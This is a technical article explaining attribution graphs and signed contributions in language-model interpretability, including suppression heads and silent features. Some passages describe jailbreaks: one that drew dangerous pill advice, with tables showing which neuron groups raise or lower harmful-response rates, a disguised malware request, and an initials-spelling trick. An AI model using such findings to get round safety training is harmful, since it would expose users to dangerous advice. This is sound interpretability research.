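The replacement model uses an estimate of every MLP's output in place of the MLP itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the original 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top token matched the original's about half the time. Errors compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

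For a single prompt, the analyst can remove the mismatch completely:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. At every layer and position, subtract the transcoder's estimate from the real MLP output. The difference is an error vector.
3. Run the replacement model with the recorded attention weights and denominators as constants, and add each error vector back.

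The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits equal the original model's on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature. Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features in the original model, because equal outputs on one prompt don't show that the two models use the same mechanism.

### Calculating an edge

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error vectors and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

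edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

w_st = sum over layers ℓ from s up to just before t of (s's output vector for ℓ) · J · (t's input vector)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and the matrix J maps a change in the residual stream at s's position in layer ℓ to the resulting change at t's position in t's layer. J sums over every path through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. If the source and target are at different positions, every path passes through at least one head.

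Suppose s has an activation of 3 and its virtual weight to t through the residual stream alone is +0.5. A head also carries s to t, with an attention weight of 0.4 and an output-value product of −2. Then w_st = 0.5 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.3, and the edge is 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9. This edge is a net value, since s adds 1.5 through the residual stream and subtracts 2.4 through the head. On another prompt, the same head might have an attention weight of only 0.1, so w_st = 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 and the edge is positive.

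Everything between one feature's threshold and the next is linear, so the incoming edges add up:

pre-activation of t = sum of all edges into t, plus a constant from any biases

A feature's pre-activation is its input before the threshold. If a feature has incoming edges of +4, +2.5 and −1.5, its pre-activation is 5. With a threshold of 3, its activation is also 5. Removing the source of the −1.5 edge raises the activation to 6.5, a change equal to the size of the edge. Removing the source of the +2.5 edge instead lowers the pre-activation to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 5 to 0, twice the size of the edge.

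One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. Only features active on the prompt have nodes, so large virtual weights between features that are never active together don't add edges to the graph, and the analyst doesn't need the co-activation corrections used for global weights.

### Michael Jordan and basketball

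The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The attribution graph has two main routes to this answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features that raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through features for basketball, whose edges raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

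Suppose the sport features add 2 to both the basketball and football logits, while the basketball features add 3 to the basketball logit and subtract 1 from the football logit. The sport features help the model name a sport but don't affect its choice between these two. The basketball features account for the whole difference, leaving the basketball logit 4 higher than the football logit. An analyst who looked only at positive edges would see that the basketball features raise "basketball" by 3 but miss the other quarter of the difference, which comes from suppressing "football".

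The graph also contains direct edges from the Michael Jordan features to the basketball logit. Attention heads carry these effects, with no other MLP features in between.

### Error nodes

An error node represents the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and position. The analyst calculates its outgoing edges as for a feature, but without multiplying the vector by a separate activation. If the real MLP output is (2, 1) and the estimate is (1.5, 1.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2). A target that reads the residual stream with the vector (1, −1) receives an edge of +0.7 from this error node.

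An edge from an error node has a sign, but the trace stops there because error nodes have no incoming edges. A weight of +0.7 may also combine the effects of several missing features, some that excited the target and some that inhibited it. In one prompt, a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see that features related to refusal were active later in the prompt but couldn't trace where they came from.

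Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at token embeddings instead of error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs mostly come from features or embeddings, and counts influential nodes more. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer and per-layer transcoder graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The per-layer graph has longer paths, so errors can enter at more places.

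### How pruning loses the sign

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph before anyone reads it. They calculate the influence of each node on the output as follows:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares that sum to 1. Call the matrix of shares A.
3. Add up the products of shares along all paths: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
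4. Average the influence on the output logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability.

The term A² covers paths with two edges, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. The sum ends because every edge runs forward. By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

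The first step removes the sign of each input. Inputs of +10 and −9 to a node therefore give the same shares as inputs of +10 and +9, 0.53 and 0.47, although the node's pre-activation is 1 in the first case and 19 in the second.

The small network with three paths shows the effect on a whole graph. With x = 1, a = 2, b = 1 and y = 4a − 2b = 6, the edges are:

| Edge | Signed value | Share of target's input |
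|---|---|---|
| x → a | +2 | 1 |
| x → b | +3 | 0.6 |
| a → b | −2 | 0.4 |
| a → y | +8 | 0.8 |
| b → y | −2 | 0.2 |

The influence of a is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88, and the influence of b is 0.20. Their traced contributions are +12 and −2. The influence scores rank a and b correctly, but they make b look like a modest contributor to y, even though removing b raises y.

A signed version divides each edge by the signed total of the target's inputs. The shares into y are then 8/6 and −2/6, and the shares into b are +3 and −2. The influence of a is 8/6 + (−2/6) × (−2) = 2, which gives a contribution of 12 when multiplied by the output of 6. The influence of b is −2/6, which gives −2. This is the basic relevance rule, and it recovers the right contributions. However, signed shares become very large when inputs nearly cancel, whereas unsigned shares never exceed 1. For example, inputs of +10 and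 −9 get signed shares of +10 and −9, but inputs of +10 and −9.99 get about +1,000 and −999.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In the small network, a's influence is then 1 and b's is 0. This removes the inhibitor from the ranking, along with the part of a's effect that comes from suppressing it. Absolute values are better for finding inhibition. They also keep a source whose paths contribute +8 and −8, which a net score would discard.

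Edges that remain after pruning keep their signs, so an analyst can still see that b inhibits y. But pruning can distort the overall balance of excitation and inhibition. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source and −0.5 from each of 18 others, for a pre-activation of 1. If pruning removes the 18 weak edges, the graph shows strong excitation and no inhibition. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a setting of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

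The fourth step also mixes signs across outputs. A feature that raises "basketball" and lowers "football" can get the same influence as a feature that raises both, even though only the first changes which sport the model prefers. An influence score is therefore a reasonable guide to which nodes to examine, but the analyst needs the signed edges to learn what those nodes do.

### Grouping features into supernodes

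A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they examined that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", because each feature that promotes "during" covers only some contexts. They therefore group related features by hand into supernodes. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and only the initial D matters for completing the acronym.

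Analysts generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Suppose two features are both active at 2, with weights of +2 and −1.5 to a target. Their edges are +4 and −3, so the group's edge is +1. An analyst would see one weak excitatory connection instead of two strong opposing ones, and turning the whole group off would lower the target by only 1. On another prompt, the first feature might be active at 1 and the second still at 2, which changes the group's edge to −1. If every member's edge has the same sign, a change in activations can alter the size of the group's edge but not its sign.

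Features with similar meanings can have effects of opposite sign. Basketball and football features are both about sport, but they have opposite effects on the basketball logit, so grouping them would combine positive and negative contributions. Conversely, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan in the Michael Jordan supernode, because it played the same role as the other features on that prompt. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

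### What frozen attention leaves out

The edges show what information the attention heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did. In the acronym prompt, the word "National" has little influence on the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to affect attention, which the graph doesn't record.

Sometimes this omission removes the main part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong positive edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. These edges correctly show that the model copied the name, but they don't explain why it copied that word rather than another. Researchers had already found induction heads in small models, which match the current word to an earlier occurrence and copy whatever followed it. The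 important step here, matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", happens in the attention scores.

The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the "B" label in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### Signed contributions to attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's score is the product, through W_QK, of the residual streams at the query position (the one that attends) and the key position (the one it may attend to). If each stream is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the score is a sum over pairs:

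score = sum over query features i and key features j of a_i × a_j × (v_i W_QK v_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Here a is a feature's activation and v is its direction. Each term is the signed contribution of a pair of features. If a query feature is active at 2, a key feature is active at 3 and the product of their directions through W_QK is −0.5, the pair lowers the score by 3. Neither feature has this effect alone, and the query feature may raise the score when paired with a different key feature.

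The analyst also needs to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has one part through attention, one through the MLP and one through the residual connection. The attention part is a sum with one signed term for each head. However, edges through an MLP are no longer linear, so they may hold only for inputs close to the particular prompt.

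For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this method recovered much of the missing explanation. At the first "Sally", certain heads matched query features for first names with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." and carried over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads used them as keys. The model stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensated. Fewer than half as many were enough when attention was frozen in the remaining heads.

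Signs help explain why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong inputs from similar features on the word "banana", so the ordinary edges didn't explain the difference. But the inputs came through different heads. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the banana-yellow pair raised the attention score and the banana-red pair lowered it. In discordance heads, both signs were reversed. When the discordance heads attended to "banana", they activated features for discordant statements, which led to "No".

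The sign of a pair's contribution to attention thus does not determine the sign of its effect on the answer. The banana-red pair contributes positively in the discordance heads and negatively in the concordance heads, and both contributions push the answer towards "No". Kamath and colleagues tested this by adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

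The softmax limits what these contributions explain because attention weights depend on differences between scores. A pair that subtracts 3 from the score at every position doesn't change the weights. If one pair adds 1 at one position and another adds 4 elsewhere, attention may still shift away from the first position. Kamath and colleagues can calculate negative contributions at all positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that determined where a head did not attend.

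### Open-source replications and per-layer transcoders

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describe several reimplementations of the method. The open-source library Circuit Tracer supports Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model, with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI released a separate library, and the website Neuronpedia lets users create graphs without using their own hardware to run the models. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there when Lindsey and colleagues wrote.

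The replications reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activates features for Texas, then features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains paths that go directly from Dallas to Austin. In GPT-2, Goodfire AI studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the second year should be later than the first. One feature, active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, suppressed numbers below 11 and promoted larger ones. Another promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task, but signed edges show a feature's effect on the output whether or not it is useful.

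Lindsey and colleagues also compared transcoder designs in GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with similar numbers of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. Imitating the original model more closely didn't always improve the graph. Adding a linear shortcut to a per-layer transcoder reduced its reconstruction error without improving its replacement score. In another test, extra training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

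Sparse features may also misrepresent the form of a computation. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a trigonometric method. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain many features that each handle a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Together, these graphs can fail to reveal the general method even when each edge is correct for its prompt.

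### Graphs of neurons

The ADAG system of Arora and colleagues uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, so it needs no transcoder and avoids reconstruction errors. It computes edges with RelP, which treats activation functions and attention weights as constants, so the graph still doesn't explain the attention weights. A neuron's score is its activation times the RelP gradient of a target, which by default is the sum of the five highest logits. ADAG keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum.

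Summing the logits can hide a neuron that raises some and lowers others. A neuron that adds 3 to "Austin" and subtracts 3 from "Texas" scores zero and is not selected, although it changes the difference between the two by 6. ADAG does keep the signed contribution of each selected neuron to each of the five logits.

ADAG uses these contributions to form supernodes automatically. For each pair of neurons, it measures the similarity of their input attributions and the similarity of their output contributions, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is −0.3, the harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average of the original values would be 0.3. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different supernodes.

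Arora and colleagues tested this on questions about state capitals. They measured the percentage of neuron pairs within a group whose contributions had opposite signs on every output. With 64 groups, this was 0.0% (rounded) for their method, 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 22.5% for the worst alternative. Some of the resulting groups were inhibitory. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group reduced this to 52.7%, while ablating a group that ADAG labelled as suppressing southern capitals increased it to 98.4%.

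The inhibitory label was less reliable on a question whose answer was Atlanta. Ablating the same group left "Atlanta" with a probability of 26.6%, while ablating several unrelated groups left it at about 34%. If the group suppresses southern capitals, ablating it should have left the probability higher. The label could still be right about the logit, since the group may suppress "Georgia", the model's preferred answer, even more than "Atlanta", so the label alone doesn't predict the change in probability.

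Arora and colleagues also studied a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) designed to obtain dangerous advice about pills. They measured each group's attribution on variants of the prompt and correlated it with how often the variant worked. Then they set each group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt and sampled 50 responses. Without these interventions, 28% of responses were harmful.

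| Group of neurons | Correlation with success | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggest. The third and fourth did the opposite. Their correlations were negative, but setting these groups to zero eliminated harmful responses. Arora and colleagues think the third group is responsible for following instructions in general. The fifth produced more harmful responses whether it was set to zero or doubled, although the increase from doubling was small for a sample of 50.

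### Images as input and output

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built graphs for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text. They trained one transcoder per layer, with 48 active features at a time, and used the same edge formula. Features combining visual and verbal concepts appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. For an image showing "1+2", the graph contained visual features for the numeral 3 in the middle layers, which suggests that the model did part of the sum with visual features. The model described an image of a six-fingered hand as having five fingers. In that graph, strong features for hands in general activated the route to "five", while features for 6 stayed about as weak as those for unrelated numbers.

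Yang and colleagues also suppressed the visual features for Mars in one prompt and activated those for Earth, and the output changed to match. They ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the results are weaker evidence about the original model. They also include at most ten output logits in a graph, enough to cover 95% of the probability. If the model suppresses a rival answer until its probability is close to zero, the graph has no node for that answer and doesn't show the negative edges that suppressed it.

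*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps. A diffusion model has no next-token logit to explain, so each graph explains one feature at one position and one step. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature can be active on many patches. Mazur and colleagues therefore added up each feature's contributions over all positions. They warn that this can hide cancellation. A feature that contributes +6 from one patch and −5 from another becomes a single node with a contribution of +1, which pruning may then remove.

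In tests of ten interventions, people compared images without knowing which one had been altered. One test was meant to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. These interventions used a transcoder only for the MLP that contained the feature and left the rest of the model unchanged. But the graphs came from an exploratory search of about 150, so the successes don't show how often a graph leads to a useful intervention.

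Mazur and colleagues also point out that the edges into a feature explain its pre-activation even when the feature is inactive. If a feature has inputs of +3 and −5, its activation is zero, but an analyst who knows to examine it can still see from its incoming edges which sources kept it inactive.

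## Suppression: silent features and heads that oppose the answer

An ordinary trace gives an analyst no reason to examine a feature that other features have switched off, even though the feature is easy to explain once selected. It therefore helps to distinguish visible suppression from hidden suppression. In visible suppression, an active component lowers an output's score, and a signed trace records a negative contribution. In hidden suppression, a component matters because it keeps another component at zero. The silenced component contributes nothing, so the trace omits both that component and its suppression.

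### Heads that lower the right name

The best-known visible suppressors are two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model chooses the next name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56. One head at a time, they took the part of the head's output that reaches the logits without passing through other heads and replaced it with the same part of its output on a sentence with three unrelated names.

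Replacing any of three heads sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Replacing either of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero), increased the difference, so in the intact model they were lowering "Mary" relative to "John". Wang and colleagues call these two heads negative name movers.

To check that the heads treat names in general this way, Wang and colleagues applied the product of matrices that identifies copying heads to the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are close to name movers with their output reversed. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output-value matrix for these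 heads, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

A circuit can closely match the model's average score even if it omits the negative heads, which oppose the answer. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without these heads or the backup heads that take over when name movers fail. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit of 26 heads was off by 0.46. The effects of omitting the negative and backup heads may have offset each other.

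### Copy suppression

Tested only on this task, the negative heads look like a defect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and concluded that it mainly corrects earlier layers that copy too readily. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
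2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

They tested the last two steps using the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. They then gave the head a query that predicts one token and compared its attention scores for every possible earlier token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score.

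The head appears to respond to what the model is about to predict. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's embedding as the query instead of a prediction of that token, the match was much weaker. This makes it less likely that the head simply matches similar vectors, which it could do because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits.

They also sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, the head attended to that token more than to almost any other, and the token was among the ten predictions the head lowered most.

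Their most demanding test removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these they kept only the part that lowered that token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They compared the result with removing the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept / KL divergence with the direct effect removed)

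Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% on the 1% of the text where removing the head changed the predictions most. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. This explanation also doesn't predict how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given context.

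Copy suppression also appears outside this head. In GPT-2 medium, the attention test identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right name, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. When an experimenter removes the head that was copying, these heads have less to suppress, which contributes to self-repair. Claude 3.5 Haiku has late-layer features that activate just before a particular word and lower that word's logit. One of them lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. These features may regulate the model's confidence, but their exact role is uncertain.

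### How lowering the right answer can reduce error

A language model's training error on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalises a confident mistake far more than it rewards extra confidence in a correct prediction. Suppose a word copied from earlier in the text has a logit 2 higher than that of its only rival, and a head reduces this lead to 1.

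| Copied word | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Wrong | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Average if right 75% of the time | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The head makes the prediction worse in three cases out of four and still reduces the average error. In this example, it reduces the average error whenever the copied word is wrong more than about 19% of the time. In the sentences about Mary and John, the copied name is always right, so an experiment on those sentences includes only cases where the head makes the prediction worse. A negative contribution on a narrow task therefore measures a component's effect on that task, and is poor evidence that the component harms the model overall.

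Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge in this way. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, while head 10.7 spreads it out and makes the model less overconfident, which fits this suggestion. But they note that this could be a side effect. Training may have produced the head to counter naive copying, or to stop the model from predicting the current word again, a particular risk when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. Shared matrices can't be the whole explanation, since negative heads also appear in models without them.

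### Inhibition that works through attention

Four other heads in the circuit, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, suppress "John" without directly lowering its logit. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing only each head's contribution to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. They call these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

At the last word of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and write a signal to the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of this signal as "don't attend to the name in first position", or in second position if the repeated name was there. A weaker part carries the identity of the repeated name. The name movers use both parts in their queries and attend to "Mary" instead. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signals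 from all four heads at once, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John".

A trace with frozen attention misses this effect. Suppose a name mover adds 5 times its attention weight to the logit of whichever name it attends to. With weights of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it adds 3 and 0.5, a difference of 2.5. Without the S-inhibition heads, both weights might be 0.35 and the difference would be zero, so the S-inhibition heads are responsible for all 2.5. But a trace that holds the weights at 0.6 and 0.1 attributes the difference to the name mover and the words it copied, and none of it to the S-inhibition heads' effect on the attention weights.

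The trace doesn't contain a negative number for "John" either. The inhibition appears only as a small positive contribution, and nothing in the trace shows that the contribution would have been larger without it. The method of Kamath and colleagues could in principle show this, because it assigns signed contributions to the attention scores themselves.

Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit that if the model suppresses whichever name appears twice, repeating the correct name, Mary, should make it fail more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the failures. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second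 "Mary", which their circuit analysis had not covered, so the experiment is better evidence for the role of repetition than for every detail of the mechanism.

### When the suppressed unit is silent

Hidden suppression needs only one changed weight in the small network with three paths:

a = ReLU(2x)

b = ReLU(3x − 2a)

y = 4a − 2b

With x = 1, a is 2, b is ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, and y is 8. A trace of the active units attributes 2 × 4 = 8, the whole output, to a. But if we set a to zero, b rises to 3 and y falls to −6, a drop of 14. The trace misses 6 of that drop because a was suppressing b, which would otherwise have subtracted 2 × 3. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition, where one unit raises the output by inhibiting a unit that would have lowered it.

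If we treat b's gate as open, the path from a through b to y contributes 2 × (−2) × (−2) = +8, for a total of 16. This is too high because a lowers b's input by 4, when a drop of 3 would have been enough to silence b.

Varying the weight from a to b shows where the trace fails.

| Weight from a to b | b | y | Traced contribution of a | Fall in y when a is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
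| −1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| −1.4 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 14 |

As long as b is slightly active, the trace captures the suppression exactly, as a product of two negative weights. Once a suppresses b completely, the traced value drops from nearly 14 to 8, so a component can get less credit for complete suppression than for nearly complete suppression.

Gradients have the same problem. At a = 2, y changes by 4 for each unit of a, so attribution patching predicts that removing a lowers y by 8. Averaging the gradient over several points on a path solves the problem only if b becomes active somewhere on that path. If a moves from 2 to 0 while x stays at 1, the gradient is 4 for the first quarter of the path and 8 for the rest. The average is 7, and 7 × (−2) = −14 is the exact effect. If x moves from 0 to 1 instead, as in Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, b = ReLU(3x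 − 4x) = 0 throughout, so the average gradient misses the suppression.

An attribution graph would omit b because only active features have nodes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) states this rule formally.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku decide whether to answer a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features that are active in almost any user-assistant exchange directly excite this group, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite the group further. Sport-related features push the model towards naming a sport, but the push towards refusing is stronger.

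When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are silent or only weakly active because features for known entities and for questions with known answers suppress them. A graph built from active features can show how the Jordan features promote "Basketball", but not that the model also had to switch off a refusal.

Interventions on the known-answer features support this account. When researchers increased these features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they reduced them on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the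 identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

The circuit suggests how some hallucinations arise. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gives the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. His name activates several known-entity features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's does. These features suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model lacks the information to answer correctly. Reducing the known-entity features substantially made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually restored the refusal.

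The opposite test asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher whose name is less familiar. The model declined, and none of the known-answer features were active. Activating them made the model invent an answer. In this account, the model hallucinates because its familiarity with a name suppresses the refusal. An explanation that lists only the features promoting the false title omits that step.

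Separate experiments with sparse autoencoders found features for known and unknown entities that can make a chat model refuse questions it could answer, or invent facts when it would otherwise have refused. These features also disrupt the attention of heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last word of the question. A graph with frozen attention would miss this effect on attention even if it included every silent feature.

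### A suppressed "No" in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a newer case, in the open model Gemma3-27B. The experimenters add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model reports one in about 40% of trials with the vector and never without it.

The paper calls the 200 transcoder features that most strongly favour "No" over "Yes" in the layers after the injection gates. Many gates are most active when there is no injection, and become less active when either the vector or its opposite is injected. Features in earlier layers, which the paper calls evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and have negative virtual weights to the gates. The injection therefore raises "Yes" by disinhibition, because the evidence carriers suppress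 the gates that promote "No".

Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, although here it mostly turns the features up. Putting the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so an analyst who traced only the support for "Yes" would have chosen features that barely affect the answer.

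The evidence carriers are much harder to isolate because their effect is spread over hundreds of thousands of features. Lowering detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 of them. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity, as we would expect if they suppress it.

Refusal also seems to suppress the model's reports. With a weaker injection, removing a direction linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but the model then also reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. The top gate responded to injections in the same way after this change, which suggests the gate does more than reflect a general tendency to refuse.

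The top gate is only partly silent, so a graph could include it and correctly show that it opposes "Yes". But the graph would measure the gate's contribution against a baseline of zero. The contribution is positive when measured against the run without an injection, because lowering the gate helped to produce "Yes".

The paper's method, steering attribution, extends this comparison to nonlinear networks by following the model as the injection strength s rises from zero:

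importance = (1 / total change in L) × integral over s of (∂L/∂A × ∂A/∂s)

Here L is the output being explained and A is the activation of one feature. If L is the difference between "Yes" and "No", a gate has a negative effect on L and its activation falls as s rises, so the product is positive. The top gate was a prominent node in the resulting graph for "bread", which agrees with the interventions. Each step in the integral takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features. The method assigns a contribution to a feature that ends at zero as long as it was active at the start or along the way.

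### Ways to find silent features

Steering attribution works because it compares two states of the model. For an ordinary prompt, the analyst has to supply the second state, usually by writing another prompt on which the suppressed feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by pairing questions about known and unknown people and examining features active on at least one question in each pair. They expect such contrasts to be important in many circuit analyses.

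A comparison run also recovers the missing credit in the small network. In that run, a is set to zero and b is 3. Relative to it, the direct contribution of a is (2 − 0) × 4 = +8, and that of the silent unit b is (0 − 3) × (−2) = +6. Together they give the full 14.

The main drawback of comparing two prompts is that the analyst must already suspect what the model might have done instead. The comparison also misses any feature that both prompts suppress. For example, the "can't answer" features may be silent on two questions that both name famous people. If the prompts differ in many ways, most of the differences between their active features will have nothing to do with the behaviour.

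A feature may also be silent because it received too little excitation, even though nothing suppressed it. In one jailbreak, a user got Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out a dangerous word from the initials of other words, and the model started to comply before it refused. Comparing this with a plain request suggested that the model had not yet combined the word with the request to make the thing it named, so its features for harmful requests lacked an input. When researchers activated a feature for that combination, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once.

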